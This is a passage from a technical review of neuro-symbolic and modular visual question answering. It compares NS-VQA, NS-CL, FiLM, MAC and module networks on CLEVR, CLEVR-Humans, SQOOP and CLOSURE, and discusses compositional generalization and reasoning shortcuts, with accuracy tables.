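| LSTM, question only | none | 27.5 | 36.5 |
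| Best generic network of Johnson and colleagues | none | 50.4 | 57.6 |
| Program generator and modules | 18,000 programs | 54.0 | 66.6 |
| FiLM | none | 56.6 | 75.9 |
| MAC | none | 57.4 | 81.5 |
| MDETR | object locations | 59.9 | 81.7 |
| IPRM | none | 63.8 | 85.5 |

The last two rows come from *Learning to Reason Iteratively and Parallelly for Complex Visual Reasoning Scenarios* (2024), which introduced IPRM, a generic network. MDETR is an earlier generic network based on the Transformer. General vision-language models have since matched these scores without training on the task. In *NePTune*, Kamali and Kordjamshidi (2025) measured 85.95% for InternVL2.5-8B, but they warn that such models' training data may include popular benchmarks.

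In 2017 the module network led the best baseline by nine points, which looked like a gain from composition, but FiLM eliminated that lead within months. Perez and colleagues attribute FiLM's advantage to flexibility, since it can adjust image features in new ways, while a fixed set of modules works poorly on questions it can't approximate.

The results fit that explanation. FiLM is the closest comparison to the module network because both were fine-tuned with the image side frozen, updating only the part that processes the question. The gap between them grew from 2.6 points before fine-tuning to 9.3 points after, so most of it appeared while the systems were adapting to human questions. NS-VQA, which runs its programs as ordinary code, got 67.8% after fine-tuning, about the same as the module network. This suggests that badly trained modules were not the main problem.

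The gap could also come from how the models were trained. FiLM learned from exact gradients on every example, while the program generator learned from one right-or-wrong reward per sampled program. With fewer than 18,000 examples, this difference alone could lower the program generator's accuracy by several points, even on questions that CLEVR's functions can express. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to sort the human questions by whether any program can express them, because the total score combines both kinds.

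MAC answered 18.5% of the test questions wrong. In its error analysis, about half of these errors, or roughly nine percentage points, were on questions that needed skills absent from CLEVR, such as "How many of the items are casting a shadow?", "Are half the items…" and "What color are the identical objects?". Another fifth of the errors, or about four points, came from faulty or ambiguous questions, so even a perfect system would fall short of 100%.

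MAC got these unfamiliar questions wrong but many others right, including "What color is the object that is a different size?". FiLM could handle some questions about reflections and partly hidden objects but not hypotheticals. It answered "rubber" when asked which shape would be most common if all the cubes were removed. Both networks could attempt such questions because neither was limited to a list of operators, but nothing guaranteed a sensible answer.

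### "What color is the object with a unique shape?"

Johnson and colleagues give this question as an example of one their modules can't express. In a scene with a red cube, a blue cube and a green cylinder, a child could tell that the answer is green.

Despite its name, CLEVR's `unique` function only unwraps a set that already has exactly one member. `same_shape` is closer to what is needed. Given one object, it returns all the others with the same shape, so `exist(same_shape(x))` tests whether any other object has x's shape. But the language cannot run this test on each object in turn, and it has no function that selects objects based on a yes-or-no result.

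The function list that Johnson and colleagues published with CLEVR allows a stronger conclusion: no arrangement of its functions will do. The program has to end in `query_color`, which needs a single object, and only `unique` produces one. Take a `unique` that has no other `unique` inside its input. That input can contain only `scene`, filters, intersections and unions, because `relate` and `same_shape` themselves need a single object. So the input is a fixed description, such as "cylinders" or "red things or metal cubes". Now pick any object that fits the description, and build a scene from two identical copies of it and one object of a different shape. The question has a clear answer, the third object, but at least two objects fit the description, so `unique` halts with an error. (If no possible object fits, the set is always empty and `unique` always halts.)

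Every program in the language therefore fails on some scene where the question makes sense. The program for "What color is the cylinder?" gives the right answer in the scene above, but when the odd one out is a cube, it gives the wrong answer or none. Learned modules don't halt, but they learned their roles from programs that follow these definitions.

With a loop and a conditional, the question is easy:

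```
for s in [cube, sphere, cylinder]:
    matches = filter_shape(s, scene())
    if count(matches) == 1:
        return query_color(unique(matches))
```

In the example scene, the loop skips cubes because there are two and spheres because there are none, then finds one cylinder and returns "green". CLEVR's language already includes everything in the program except the loop, the conditional and the constant 1.

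### The proposal for a Turing-complete set

A simpler fix would be to add one operator that keeps only objects with a unique shape. This is easy in Johnson and colleagues' system because all modules share a design. But someone has to notice that the operator is missing and supply programs that use it, and the next question, perhaps about the most common colour, may need another operator. The team describes finding and learning new modules automatically, without program labels, as an open problem.

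They suggest instead making the set of modules Turing-complete, or able to express any computation a computer can carry out, by adding loops and if/then/else to the existing functions. Nobody would then have to add further modules. A loop could apply one module to each member of a set and combine the results.

The team calls learning to write such programs with limited supervision an open research challenge, and their results suggest why. REINFORCE failed to find CLEVR programs from scratch even in a language without loops. Adding control flow enlarges the search and creates many more wrong programs that happen to return "green". A conditional also needs a definite yes or no in the middle of the program, but these modules pass each other blocks of numbers. Forcing a decision there adds another point that backpropagation can't cross.

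Turing-completeness also guarantees less than it seems to. It allows any computation on the modules' outputs, but it doesn't add new kinds of visual information. Adding control flow would make "Are half the items red?" answerable, since the question needs only counting and arithmetic. But "How many of the items are casting a shadow?" needs a module that detects shadows, which a loop over shapes, colours and positions can't replace.

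Kamali and Kordjamshidi later measured the effects of the two kinds of addition separately on CLEVR-Humans. They started from a neuro-symbolic system with logic-like programs and concepts learned from CLEVR, which scored 56.1%. Replacing those concepts with a vision-language model's judgements raised accuracy to 68.5%, and switching to Python programs with loops and conditionals raised it to 87.7%. A large language model wrote the programs, so the system did not have to learn to program from rewards.

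The 19-point gain from the second change probably overstates the value of loops. On human questions, 97% of the Python programs ran without an error, compared with 70% of those in the older notation, so part of the gain may come from using a language that the program writer was better at writing. The vision-language model alone was also only 1.7 points behind the full system.

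## Hand-written executors: NS-VQA and the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner

The modules that Johnson and colleagues trained to filter and count often failed when familiar colours and shapes appeared in new combinations. Ordinary code doesn't have this problem, since a function that counts the items in a list works on any list. But to use such code on an image, a system must first produce a list of the objects in it. In *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018) used neural networks to produce the list and write the program, and used hand-written functions for all the reasoning. Their system, NS-VQA, answered 99.8% of CLEVR's questions correctly.

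### A table of objects and 40 functions

NS-VQA begins with a scene parser. Mask R-CNN, a standard network for finding and outlining objects, marks each object and names its size, shape, material and colour. A second network estimates the object's position in three dimensions. One of the paper's scenes looks like this after parsing (positions omitted):

| Object | Size | Shape | Material | Colour |
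|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | large | sphere | rubber | gray |
| 2 | small | cube | metal | gray |
| 3 | large | cylinder | rubber | gray |
| 4 | large | sphere | metal | red |
| 5 | small | sphere | metal | red |
| 6 | small | cube | rubber | yellow |

The question is what the gray ball of the same size as the cylinder is made of. A program generator, again built from LSTMs, writes the program in CLEVR's language, and Python functions run it on the table. `filter_shape[cylinder]` and `unique` return object 3. `same_size` returns the other large objects, 1 and 4. The gray and sphere filters leave object 1, and `query_material` reads "rubber" from its row.

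The executor has 40 such functions, counting each colour, shape, material and size filter separately. They are correct in every context because programmers wrote them to be, so they meet the assumption behind the induction over L(F). A wrong answer can come only from a wrong table or a wrong program. Unlike Johnson and colleagues' modules, the functions also enforce types. If a program applies a filter to a number, the executor raises an error and the system guesses at random.

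### 270 programs and 4,000 labelled images

Hand-written operators also remove the deadlock in training, because the executor is correct from the start. Yi and colleagues first trained the program generator on a few program labels, drawn evenly from CLEVR's 90 question templates, then trained it further with REINFORCE on the full set of questions and answers.

| Program labels | Labels per template | Overall accuracy (%) | Counting (%) | Comparing numbers (%) |
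|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 | 74.4 | 64.5 | 53.7 |
| 180 | 2 | 89.5 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
| 270 | 3 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.9 |

With 9,000 program labels, Johnson and colleagues' system reached only 88.6% accuracy and recovered only about half of the correct programs, so many of its right answers came from programs that didn't match the correct ones. NS-VQA recovered 88% of the correct programs with 500 labels. Some mismatches are harmless. For example, one NS-VQA program intersects its result with the whole scene, which changes nothing.

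The 270 program labels are only part of the supervision. The scene parser was trained on 4,000 images labelled with an outline, four attributes and a 3D position for every object. With three to ten objects per image, that is 12,000 to 40,000 labelled objects. These are module labels for the perception that feeds the operators. CLEVR doesn't include outlines, so the team rendered new images with CLEVR's software, which generated the labels automatically. For photographs, people would have to outline and label every object by hand.

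A new domain also needs new functions. To apply NS-VQA to scenes from Minecraft, the team added operators such as one that picks the closest object, and a hierarchy in which a wolf is an animal and an animal is a creature. With 500 program labels, the system reached 87.3% accuracy. Most of its errors came from the scene parser misreading objects hidden behind others.

### When shape depends on colour

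CLEVR-CoGenT is the version of CLEVR that swaps the colours of cubes and cylinders between training and test. If exact logic were enough for compositional generalization, NS-VQA should do well on it. At first it did worse than Johnson and colleagues' modules, which had scored 73.7% on the swapped colours. Yi and colleagues then changed only the scene parser:

| How the scene parser trained | Original colours (%) | Swapped colours (%) |
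|---|---|---|
| Original colours only | 99.8 | 63.9 |
| Then fine-tuned on swapped colours | 64.9 | 98.9 |
| Then fine-tuned on both | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| Original colours only, but shape read from grey images | 99.6 | 98.4 |
| Ordinary CLEVR, with all colours | 99.8 | 99.7 |

The scene parser had learned to infer shape from colour. In its training images, every red object that isn't a sphere is a cylinder, so the parser recorded red cubes in the table as cylinders. Fine-tuning it on only the swapped colours produced the opposite mistake. The last row shows that the rest of the system was sound, because the program generator was still trained only on the original colours.

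The detector's design may have made things worse. For ordinary CLEVR, it sorts objects into 48 combined classes such as "blue rubber cube", and the restricted training images contain examples of only 32 of them. The greyscale fix works because a designer built in the knowledge that shape doesn't depend on colour. Although the operators recombined perfectly, the concepts they relied on needed this fix before they could do the same.

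### Why human questions stop at 68%

Yi and colleagues also fine-tuned NS-VQA on CLEVR-Humans, the questions that crowdworkers wrote about CLEVR images. They varied the number of program labels in the first stage of training:

| Program labels | Johnson and colleagues' modules (%) | NS-VQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38.7 | 60.2 |
| 200 | 40.1 | 65.2 |
| 500 | 49.2 | 67.8 |
| 1,000 | 63.4 | 67.8 |
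| 18,000 | 66.6 | 67.0 |

NS-VQA needs far fewer labels, but it stops improving at 500. Perception is an unlikely cause, since these are ordinary CLEVR images, which it parses almost perfectly. The executor is also an unlikely cause, since the module network ends up with almost the same score. The remaining candidates are CLEVR's list of operators and the program generator.

The plateau by itself doesn't show whether no program can express the remaining questions or the generator misreads their wording. More training can't help with a question that no program expresses. But the extra training would also do little to correct misreadings, because all the added program labels were for CLEVR's template sentences, which teach the generator little about how people phrase things.

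The error analysis of MAC, the generic network, gives a rough estimate of NS-VQA's ceiling. MAC lost about nine points on questions that needed new skills and about four on faulty questions. If those were the only questions out of reach, NS-VQA could get about 87%, and misreading would account for most of the other 20 points it lost. But the true ceiling must be lower, because MAC also answered some questions that CLEVR's operators can't express, such as the one about "the object that is a different size".

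*VQA with no questions-answers training* (2018) documents both kinds of failure on CLEVR-Humans. Unfamiliar phrasing made its system invent concepts that weren't in the question. Even when the system parsed a question well, it could lack a detector for a concept and return "Unknown relation 'in between'". NS-VQA probably lost many points to both its vocabulary and its program generator, although this is only an inference. The gap between template questions and human ones has persisted. *NeSyCoCo* (2024) reports 99.7% on CLEVR for a newer neuro-symbolic system, and Kamali and Kordjamshidi list the same system at 56.12% on CLEVR-Humans.

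### Learning what "red" means from answers

The year after NS-VQA, Jiayuan Mao and colleagues wanted to remove its need for program and attribute labels. *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* presents their system, NS-CL, which keeps a hand-written executor but learns its concepts from answers.

The difficulty is that NS-VQA's table is all or nothing. An object is either red or not, so a tiny change in the vision network usually changes nothing in the answer, and there is no gradient to learn from. NS-CL replaces the table's entries with probabilities. A network describes each object i as a vector oᵢ. For each attribute, such as colour, a small network u extracts the relevant part of that description. Each concept, such as "red", is a learned vector v in the same space. The probability that the object is red depends on how closely the two vectors align:

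P(object i is red) = σ((cos(u(oᵢ), v_red) − γ) / τ)

Here cos measures the similarity between two vectors, σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and γ and τ are constants. A set of objects becomes a list of probabilities, one for each object, and the operators become simple arithmetic:

| Operator | In NS-VQA | In NS-CL |
|---|---|---|
| `filter` | keep the matching objects | take the smaller of two probabilities |
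| `union` | merge two sets | take the larger of two probabilities |
| `exist` | check whether any object is left | take the largest probability in the set |
| `count` | count the objects | add up the probabilities |

Suppose the question is "Is there a red cube?" and the scene has two objects. The first is red with probability 0.8 and a cube with probability 0.6. The second is red with probability 0.3 and a cube with probability 0.9. Filtering leaves 0.6 for the first object and 0.3 for the second, so `exist` returns 0.6. If the right answer is "yes", the gradient passes back through the arithmetic and raises the first object's cube probability, even though nobody labeled that object as a cube.

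The choice of program is still discrete, so NS-CL trains its program generator with REINFORCE and a search. Once the concepts are good enough, the system lists every possible program for a question, runs them all and keeps those that give the right answer. Some of these are right by accident, but a wrong program usually fails in some other scene. NS-CL therefore weights each program by the probability the generator already gives it, and the accidental ones lose influence over many examples.

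NS-CL learns successfully only if its training examples come in the right order. It starts with questions about single objects, moves on to spatial relations, and then to the full range of questions, while the scenes grow from at most three objects to ten. When the team removed the gradual growth in scene size, perception stayed no better than random guessing, and when they removed the ordering of questions, joint training did not converge.

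### What the designers still supplied

NS-CL uses no program or attribute labels, but it relies on a hand-written DSL of 13 operations and a list of concept words, each marked in advance as an attribute, an object property or a relation. "Red", for example, was marked as describing an object before the system learned what red looks like. Its object detector was trained on 4,000 images with a box drawn around every object.

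The lessons also contain information about programs, because the team sorted questions by the depth of their correct programs. This is easy when software generates the questions, but questions written by people would need annotation. The team also added a question template because, in CLEVR, a filter always follows a spatial relation, and NS-CL was learning the relations poorly.

### What NS-CL's results measure

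NS-CL scored 98.9% on CLEVR after training on 5,000 images, less than a tenth of the training set. The team compared it with MAC and with TbD, a 2018 module network trained on 700,000 program labels:

| System | All training images (%) | A tenth of the images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NS-CL | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| MAC | 98.9 | 67.3 |
| TbD | 99.1 | 54.2 |

The models perform almost equally well when trained on all the data, but NS-CL is far ahead when there is little data, because it only has to learn what the words mean, while the others must also learn how to count and compare. Its lead over MAC may be smaller than it appears in the table, since MAC's own developers reported 85.5% accuracy after training on a tenth of CLEVR.

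The team then trained the systems on small scenes and short questions, and tested them on larger scenes and longer questions:

| Accuracy (%) | NS-CL | TbD | Johnson and colleagues' modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small scenes, short questions | 98.9 | 98.8 | 96.1 |
| Small scenes, all questions | 98.9 | 94.5 | 92.1 |
| All scenes, short questions | 98.7 | 94.3 | 91.5 |
| All scenes, all questions | 98.8 | 91.9 | 90.9 |

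NS-CL loses no accuracy on the longer questions, as the induction predicts for operators that are correct in any context. But this tests only the executors, because all three program generators were trained on the full dataset, including long questions. When Johnson and colleagues trained their whole system on short questions, its accuracy on long ones was 55.3%. Here, with a generator trained on long programs, their modules lose only four points on longer questions. The two tests divide the questions differently, but the comparison suggests that most of the earlier failure came from the generator.

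NS-CL could also learn a new colour from little data. After training without any purple objects, it needed 100 images to reach 93.9% on scenes that contained them, 4.6 points more than Johnson and colleagues' modules. On CLEVR-CoGenT it learned to judge shape by colour, as NS-VQA had. The team got 98.9% on the swapped colours by using attribute networks they had trained beforehand and frozen, so NS-CL did not have to separate shape from colour using the restricted scenes.

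### Photographs and robots

Perception is a much larger obstacle in photographs. In *Neuro-Symbolic Visual Reasoning*, Amizadeh, Palangi and colleagues (2020) built an executor from first-order logic and tested it on GQA, a collection of 22 million generated questions about real images. The executor's language covers 98% of these questions. Given the correct program and a correct description of the scene, it answered 96% of questions correctly, and nearly all the remaining errors were mistakes in the annotations. With correct programs but a standard object detector's output in place of the correct scene description, its accuracy was 51.86%. MAC scored 55.37% from the same detector output, and LXMERT, a generic network pretrained on images and text, scored 61.07%.

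Software generated GQA's questions from programs, as it did CLEVR's, which makes the high coverage less impressive. The 44-point drop is more informative because it shows that exact logic can't compensate for an unreliable description of the scene, while a generic network can use what it has learned about likely answers.

Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu (2025) extend the approach from questions to actions in *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts*. They define a concept as a set of parameters, a short program and one or more neural representations. The concept "left of" takes two objects and classifies the pair. "Put left of" adds a precondition (the robot is holding the first object), a postcondition (the first object is left of the second) and a controller that produces the movements. Because the postcondition reuses "left of", a robot can use what a vision system has already learned.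 In one project they describe, researchers transferred visual concepts from images to a robot and trained only the movements.

Mao and colleagues see a drawback in these systems, many of which rely on a predefined DSL for both operators like `filter` and the list of concepts. Replacing the DSL with a general programming language would allow loops and recursion, but gradients can vanish or explode over long programs, which makes the concepts harder to learn. Researchers also built the existing systems for images, 3D scenes, human motion and robots separately, so these systems share little.

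### Right answers from wrong symbols

NS-CL's designers named a vector "red" and trained it on answers, but this doesn't guarantee that the vector represents the color. NS-CL answered one question about a real photograph correctly after locating a dish instead of the cake. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) surveys these *reasoning shortcuts*, in which a system grounds its concepts incorrectly but still gives accurate answers that obey its rules.

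One of their examples is a system that learns to read images of two handwritten digits from their sum. Suppose it trains on just two examples, a 4 and a 5 with the answer 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the answer 5. It can read the 4 as a 3 and the 5 as a 6 and still get 9. There are ten ways to make 9 from two digits and six ways to make 5, so 60 different readings fit the data, and only one is right. More examples can help, because a pair of 4s with the answer 8 would leave only the correct reading of a 4, provided the same network reads both images.

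Some tasks stay ambiguous no matter how much data there is. For example, a self-driving car may have the rule that it must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light. A system that confuses the two always makes the correct decision, because the rule treats them alike. The error appears only when the rule changes. If the same system is used in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, it will drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

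In general, let f* be the intended mapping from images to concepts and β the fixed rules that turn concepts into answers. Training on answers can require only that

β(f(x)) = β(f*(x))

for every image x. If β gives the same answer for two different sets of concepts, a wrong f can do exactly as well as f*. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries of this kind in the rules, and proposes searching for them exhaustively and adding constraints until none remain.

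CLEVR is unusually safe in this respect because many of its answers name a concept directly. A system that calls red things "blue" will answer "What color is the cube?" incorrectly when the cube is red. This is probably why NS-CL classified object properties with about 99% accuracy after training on answers. It did less well on spatial relations, which are never the answer to a CLEVR question.

Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy, but Marconato and colleagues note that labels are expensive and that finding an effective remedy without them remains an open problem. Labels also aren't enough if the training data is unrepresentative. NS-VQA had a shape label for every object in the CoGenT training images and still learned to recognise cubes by their colour.

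### Whether grounding is enough

Even a system with well-grounded symbols may not be able to reason with them in new ways. Shahid and Rothe (2026) tested this in *Grounding vs. Compositionality* with picture puzzles such as Sudoku. They gave all their models the rules of the puzzle as logical formulas, but the models had to learn how to apply them.

The baseline model learned to go from the picture to the finished solution in one step. The full model, called iLTN, works in many steps. It keeps a probability for every digit in every cell, measures how badly these probabilities break the rules, adjusts them and repeats. Its training rewards progress towards the solution at each step. Both models recognised the training digits with about 95% accuracy, but they differed greatly on new kinds of puzzle:

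| Test | One-step baseline | iLTN |
|---|---|---|
| Clues use digits never seen in training | 4 of 50 solved | 31 of 50 solved |
| New arithmetic rules added | 22% | 52% |
| Hard puzzles after training on easier ones | 4% | 36% |
| Overall accuracy | 11.3% | 51.2% |

Shahid and Rothe conclude that grounding is necessary for compositional generalization but not sufficient. Their results support the claim that it is not sufficient, since the baseline could read the digits and still failed. However, the baseline lacked both the repeated steps and the training signal for them, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

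The evidence that grounding is necessary is weaker. It comes from a third model, which received the correct symbols instead of pictures and trained only on reasoning. This model solved on average eight fewer puzzles out of 50 than the full one. But it had perfect grounding, so its poor results can't show what happens without grounding. Shahid and Rothe suggest that learning from uncertain perception made the full model's reasoning more robust, which is a different claim. The first test even suggests that grounding isn't necessary, since iLTN named almost none of the unseen digits correctly. It could still tell them apart, which is enough to apply the rule that all digits in a row must differ.

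NS-VQA and NS-CL avoid the problem that made the baseline fail because their designers wrote the reasoning steps by hand. In these systems, correct grounding and a correct program guarantee the right answer, but only for questions that the operators can express.

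## Two tests of recombination: SQOOP and CLOSURE

By the end of 2018, several generic networks had matched the module networks on ordinary CLEVR questions. Those scores showed little about recombination, because CLEVR's training and test questions come from the same templates. Two datasets from work led by Dzmitry Bahdanau test it directly. SQOOP asks about pairs of familiar objects that never appeared together in a training question. CLOSURE uses familiar phrases in positions where they never occurred in training. The operators can express every question in both datasets, so a missing operator can't explain a wrong answer.

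### Two generic networks, FiLM and MAC

FiLM is an ordinary image network that the question adjusts. The image network computes feature maps, which are grids recording how strongly some learned visual pattern appears at each location. A second network reads the question and picks two numbers for each map F, a scale γ and a shift β, which turn it into

γF + β

A large γ amplifies a pattern, a γ of zero removes it and a negative γ reverses it. The CLEVR version makes these adjustments in four blocks of 128 maps, so the question affects image processing only through 4 × 128 × 2 = 1,024 numbers. The same scale and shift apply at every location, so the question can't adjust a pattern in just one part of the image. Perez and colleagues found that this was usually enough to pick out the right objects. FiLM answered 97.7% of CLEVR's questions correctly without program labels.

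MAC works in steps, a little like a program. At each step, a control unit puts weights on the words of the question, which determine what the step does. A read unit then puts weights on regions of the image, based on those words and a memory of earlier steps, and a write unit adds the result to the memory. When a question described a purple cylinder only by its position, MAC first found a tiny blue block, then the sphere in front of the block, then the cylinder. But MAC's steps have no names or fixed roles, and one step can blend several words.

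According to *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning*, which introduced MAC, module networks are worse at generalising because of their rigid structure and fixed set of modules. The results on SQOOP showed the opposite, as long as people chose the structure.

### SQOOP: training on 144 questions out of 5,040

Each SQOOP image is a small picture of five scattered letters and digits. Every question has the form "Is there an A left of a K?". With 36 characters and four relations (left of, right of, above and below), there are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 questions. *Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) varies the difficulty by changing how many different second objects, k, appear with each first object in training. The training set has 36 × 4 × k questions. The hardest split has k = 1, which leaves 144 questions for training and 4,896 for testing.

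Every training set has a million examples, so the hardest split has about 6,900 images for each question, but its questions have little variety. If every training question that starts with A ends with K, a network can treat the pair as a single unit and still answer every training question correctly.

The images are also designed so that a model can't reliably answer by finding only one of the two objects. When the answer to "Is there an A left of a K?" is "no", the picture still contains an A, a K, an A to the left of something else, and something else to the left of a K.

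The module network has three modules, one for each word of the question. The team decided which word each module gets and compared two ways of connecting them:

- Tree: `left_of(A(image), K(image))`
- Chain: `left_of(K(A(image)))`

| System | Error on the hardest split (%) |
|---|---|
| Module network, tree | near 0 |
| MAC | 13.67 |
| FiLM | 34.73 |
| Module network, chain | near 50, which is guessing |

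When training included all 5,040 questions, MAC and FiLM had error rates below 1%, and the chain also had little difficulty. So all three could answer this kind of question, but they handled new pairs differently. Five chain networks trained on the hardest split barely agreed with one another on the test questions, so their answers were close to random.

MAC's average doesn't show how much its runs differed. Three of its 15 runs had an error of about 0.5%. In the successful runs, one step focused strongly on the first object word and another on the second, much as in the tree. MAC can therefore find a compositional solution, but on this split it usually didn't. FiLM's error was around 30% in every run.

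### Why the tree matters

In the chain, the module for K takes the output of the module for A as input. If K followed only A in training, its module never processed anything else, but at test time it may receive the output of the module for B. In the tree, the module for K always takes the image as input, so a new partner doesn't change its input.

Only the relation module receives a new input, a pair of outputs that it never received together during training. It can handle the pair if those outputs encode the objects' locations but not their identities. Bahdanau and colleagues designed the tree with this division of work in mind.

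The question sampling suggests that the division did emerge. In the hardest training set, every object comes first in some question, and its partner is drawn at random from the other 35. The chance that a given object is never drawn as a partner is (34/35)³⁵, or about 36%, so on average about 13 of the 36 objects never come second. The `left_of` module never received those objects as its second input during training, yet the tree answered questions about them almost perfectly. This would be hard to explain unless the object modules shared a common output format.

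The induction over L(F) relied on the assumption that operators work on any correct input, whatever step produced it. A good layout makes that assumption easier to satisfy by limiting how much each module's inputs can vary. Giving every module in the chain direct access to the image raised accuracy to about the level of the generic networks.

### Learning the structure instead of supplying it

The tree and the assignment of words to modules together form a correct program for every question. To test whether training could discover them, the team fixed one and let the system learn the other.

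For the layout, the system chose between only the tree and the chain. It kept a probability p for the tree and averaged the two answers:

p(yes) = p · p(yes | tree) + (1 − p) · p(yes | chain)

The team tested two kinds of module. Residual modules, adapted from Johnson and colleagues, have separate weights for each word. Find modules, adapted from Hu and colleagues, share most of their weights across words, and each word only rescales the features.

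| Starting p | Residual: error (%) | Residual: final p | Find: error (%) | Find: final p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31.89 | 0.08 | 47.54 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.64 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

These figures are for the hardest split. Systems that started with a low probability for the tree layout never found it. Bahdanau and colleagues point out that even a starting probability of 0.1 is generous, since the number of possible layouts grows exponentially in harder tasks.

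The failure probably occurred because the answers did little to push training towards the tree. With 144 questions, a chain can fit the training data as well as a tree can. With 18 partners per object, three of five residual systems that started at 0.1 moved towards the tree, and all those that started at 0.5 reached it.

The residual system that started at 0.5 did well without settling on one of its two layouts. Tested separately, the tree was right about 99% of the time and the chain about 60%. The chain's answers were mostly random, so the tree's usually determined the average.

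In the other experiment, the team fixed the tree and let each module learn how much weight to give each word. Average error on the hardest split was 27.19%, twice that of MAC. In that split's training questions, the first object determines the second, so a module that should look for K can attend to the word "A" and still fit the data. When each object had two partners, this shortcut no longer fit, and the modules usually learned the word assignments that the team had otherwise set by hand. Nine of ten runs were almost perfect, compared with one of ten for MAC.

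Much of the module network's advantage on the hardest split therefore comes from hand-made structure. *A Neurosymbolic Agent System for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2025) similarly describes the generalization of module networks in general as limited by the quality and quantity of the programs or annotations that train the layout predictor.

### CLOSURE: familiar phrases in new positions

SQOOP has a single sentence pattern, while CLOSURE has the longer and more varied questions of CLEVR. A CLEVR question can identify an object by its position ("left of the red cube") or by a matching phrase, which names a property it shares with another object ("the same size as the red cube"). CLEVR's generator never uses matching phrases in questions that compare two objects or next to "and" or "or", and it never puts a spatial phrase inside a matching phrase.

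In CLOSURE, Bahdanau and colleagues put matching phrases in those missing positions. One test has questions like "What color is the thing left of the red cylinder and the same size as the red block?". Another has "How many things are cubes, or cylinders the same size as the red object?". The seven tests have 3,600 questions each. The images are ordinary CLEVR images, so the perceptual task doesn't change.

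The CLOSURE team trained every system on CLEVR and tested it without further training. Two of the systems below received the correct program for each question at test time, which isolates the executor. "Tensor modules" are those of Johnson and colleagues, and "vector modules" are the CLOSURE team's new design.

| Accuracy (%) | FiLM | MAC | NS-VQA | Tensor modules, correct programs | Vector modules, correct programs |
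|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching phrase that contains a spatial one | 93.4 | 99.0 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 98.5 |
| Spatial phrase that contains a matching one | 62.0 | 76.8 | 97.3 | 79.3 | 98.7 |
| Comparison with a matching phrase | 66.2 | 65.3 | 96.1 | 90.7 | 98.5 |
| Comparison with a matching and a spatial phrase | 65.8 | 66.2 | 95.4 | 91.2 | 98.4 |
| "And" with a matching and a spatial phrase | 41.4 | 63.7 | 33.3 | 64.9 | 86.3 |
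| "Or" with a matching phrase | 34.4 | 75.2 | 69.5 | 44.8 | 91.5 |
| "Or" with a matching and a spatial phrase | 35.2 | 70.4 | 50.4 | 47.9 | 88.6 |

On the most similar ordinary CLEVR questions, every system except FiLM scored about 90% or more on all seven types.

NS-VQA's results are the most surprising, because its executor is exact code and it parses CLEVR images almost perfectly. Nearly all its errors must therefore come from wrong programs. Its program generator was trained on program labels for all 700,000 training questions, but none of those questions combined a matching phrase with "and". If the "and" questions are split equally among colour, shape, size and material, random guessing would score about 36%, slightly more than NS-VQA's 33.3%. Its scores on the three tests with "and" or "or" also varied widely between training runs.

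The same generator hurt the vector modules just as much. Their accuracy on the "and" test fell from 86.3% to 32.5% when they used its programs instead of the correct ones. MAC, which doesn't use programs, beat NS-VQA on all three tests with "and" or "or", but was 20 to 31 points behind on three of the other tests.

### What modules pass to each other

The tensor modules, by contrast, failed even with the correct program. They scored 44.8% on the simpler "or" test, compared with 94.4% on similar CLEVR questions. That is only about 12 percentage points above random guessing, which would score 33% because the answers 1, 2 and 3 are equally common in that test.

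Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that the failures came from the interface between modules. A tensor module passes on 128 grids, which hold 25,088 numbers in all. Marking a set of objects takes far fewer, and the rest can carry information about how the set was computed. Later modules can come to rely on that information in training, then fail when it changes.

Their vector module leaves much less room. It works like a small FiLM network, in which the operator's name and the outputs of earlier modules set the scales and shifts applied to the original image features. It then passes on only the largest value from each of the 128 feature maps. With correct programs, these modules did about as well on six of the seven tests as on similar CLEVR questions. On the "and" test, they scored 86.3%, compared with 98.1% on similar CLEVR questions.

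The vector design differs from the tensor design in several ways, so the team also tried intermediate versions. Giving every tensor module access to the image did not close the gap, and neither did also sharing weights between the modules. The team concluded that reducing the output to a vector was a key cause of the improvement.

The evidence for this is good but not conclusive. The version with shared weights also attached its inputs to the image features instead of turning them into scales and shifts, and it was weaker on ordinary CLEVR questions, scoring 94.8% against about 98% for the others. The experiment therefore doesn't fully separate the effect of the interface's size from the effect of how modules use it.

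### Why tensor modules pass one test and fail the other

SQOOP's residual modules also pass on large blocks of numbers, yet they generalised almost perfectly when arranged in a tree. The CLOSURE paper leaves this discrepancy as an open question.

The most likely explanation is that the two tests vary different things. Every SQOOP question, in both training and testing, has the same layout, in which an object module receives the image and feeds a relation module. Only four relation modules process the outputs of all 36 object modules, which pushes those outputs towards a common format.

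CLOSURE changes the layout. A program for an "or" question might end with `same_size`, `filter_shape[cylinder]`, `union`, `count`. In CLEVR, `union` often receives the output of a filter, but not of a filter whose own input came from `same_size`. This difference would not affect `union` if the filter passed on only which objects it had selected. But each tensor module adds its result to its input, so traces of `same_size` can pass through the filter, and training never required `union` to ignore them.

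The chain's failure on SQOOP fits this explanation, because the same kinds of module had to process outputs from modules they had never followed. The results on the two datasets may therefore be consistent. Tensor modules seem to generalise when their inputs stay similar and to fail when a new arrangement changes those inputs. No experiment has tested this directly, for instance by giving SQOOP several layouts and holding some out.

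### Repair with 252 examples

The CLOSURE team next measured how easily each system could recover. They added 36 examples from each test, 252 in all, to the CLEVR training set and repeated them many times so that they would count. NS-VQA trained once with program labels for the new questions and once with only their answers:

| Accuracy after training on the new examples (%) | "And" test | Other six tests |
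|---|---|---|
| NS-VQA, with program labels | 100 | 100 |
| NS-VQA, answers only | 51.2 | 99.5–100 |
| Vector modules, with program labels | 87.8 | 89.9–98.5 |
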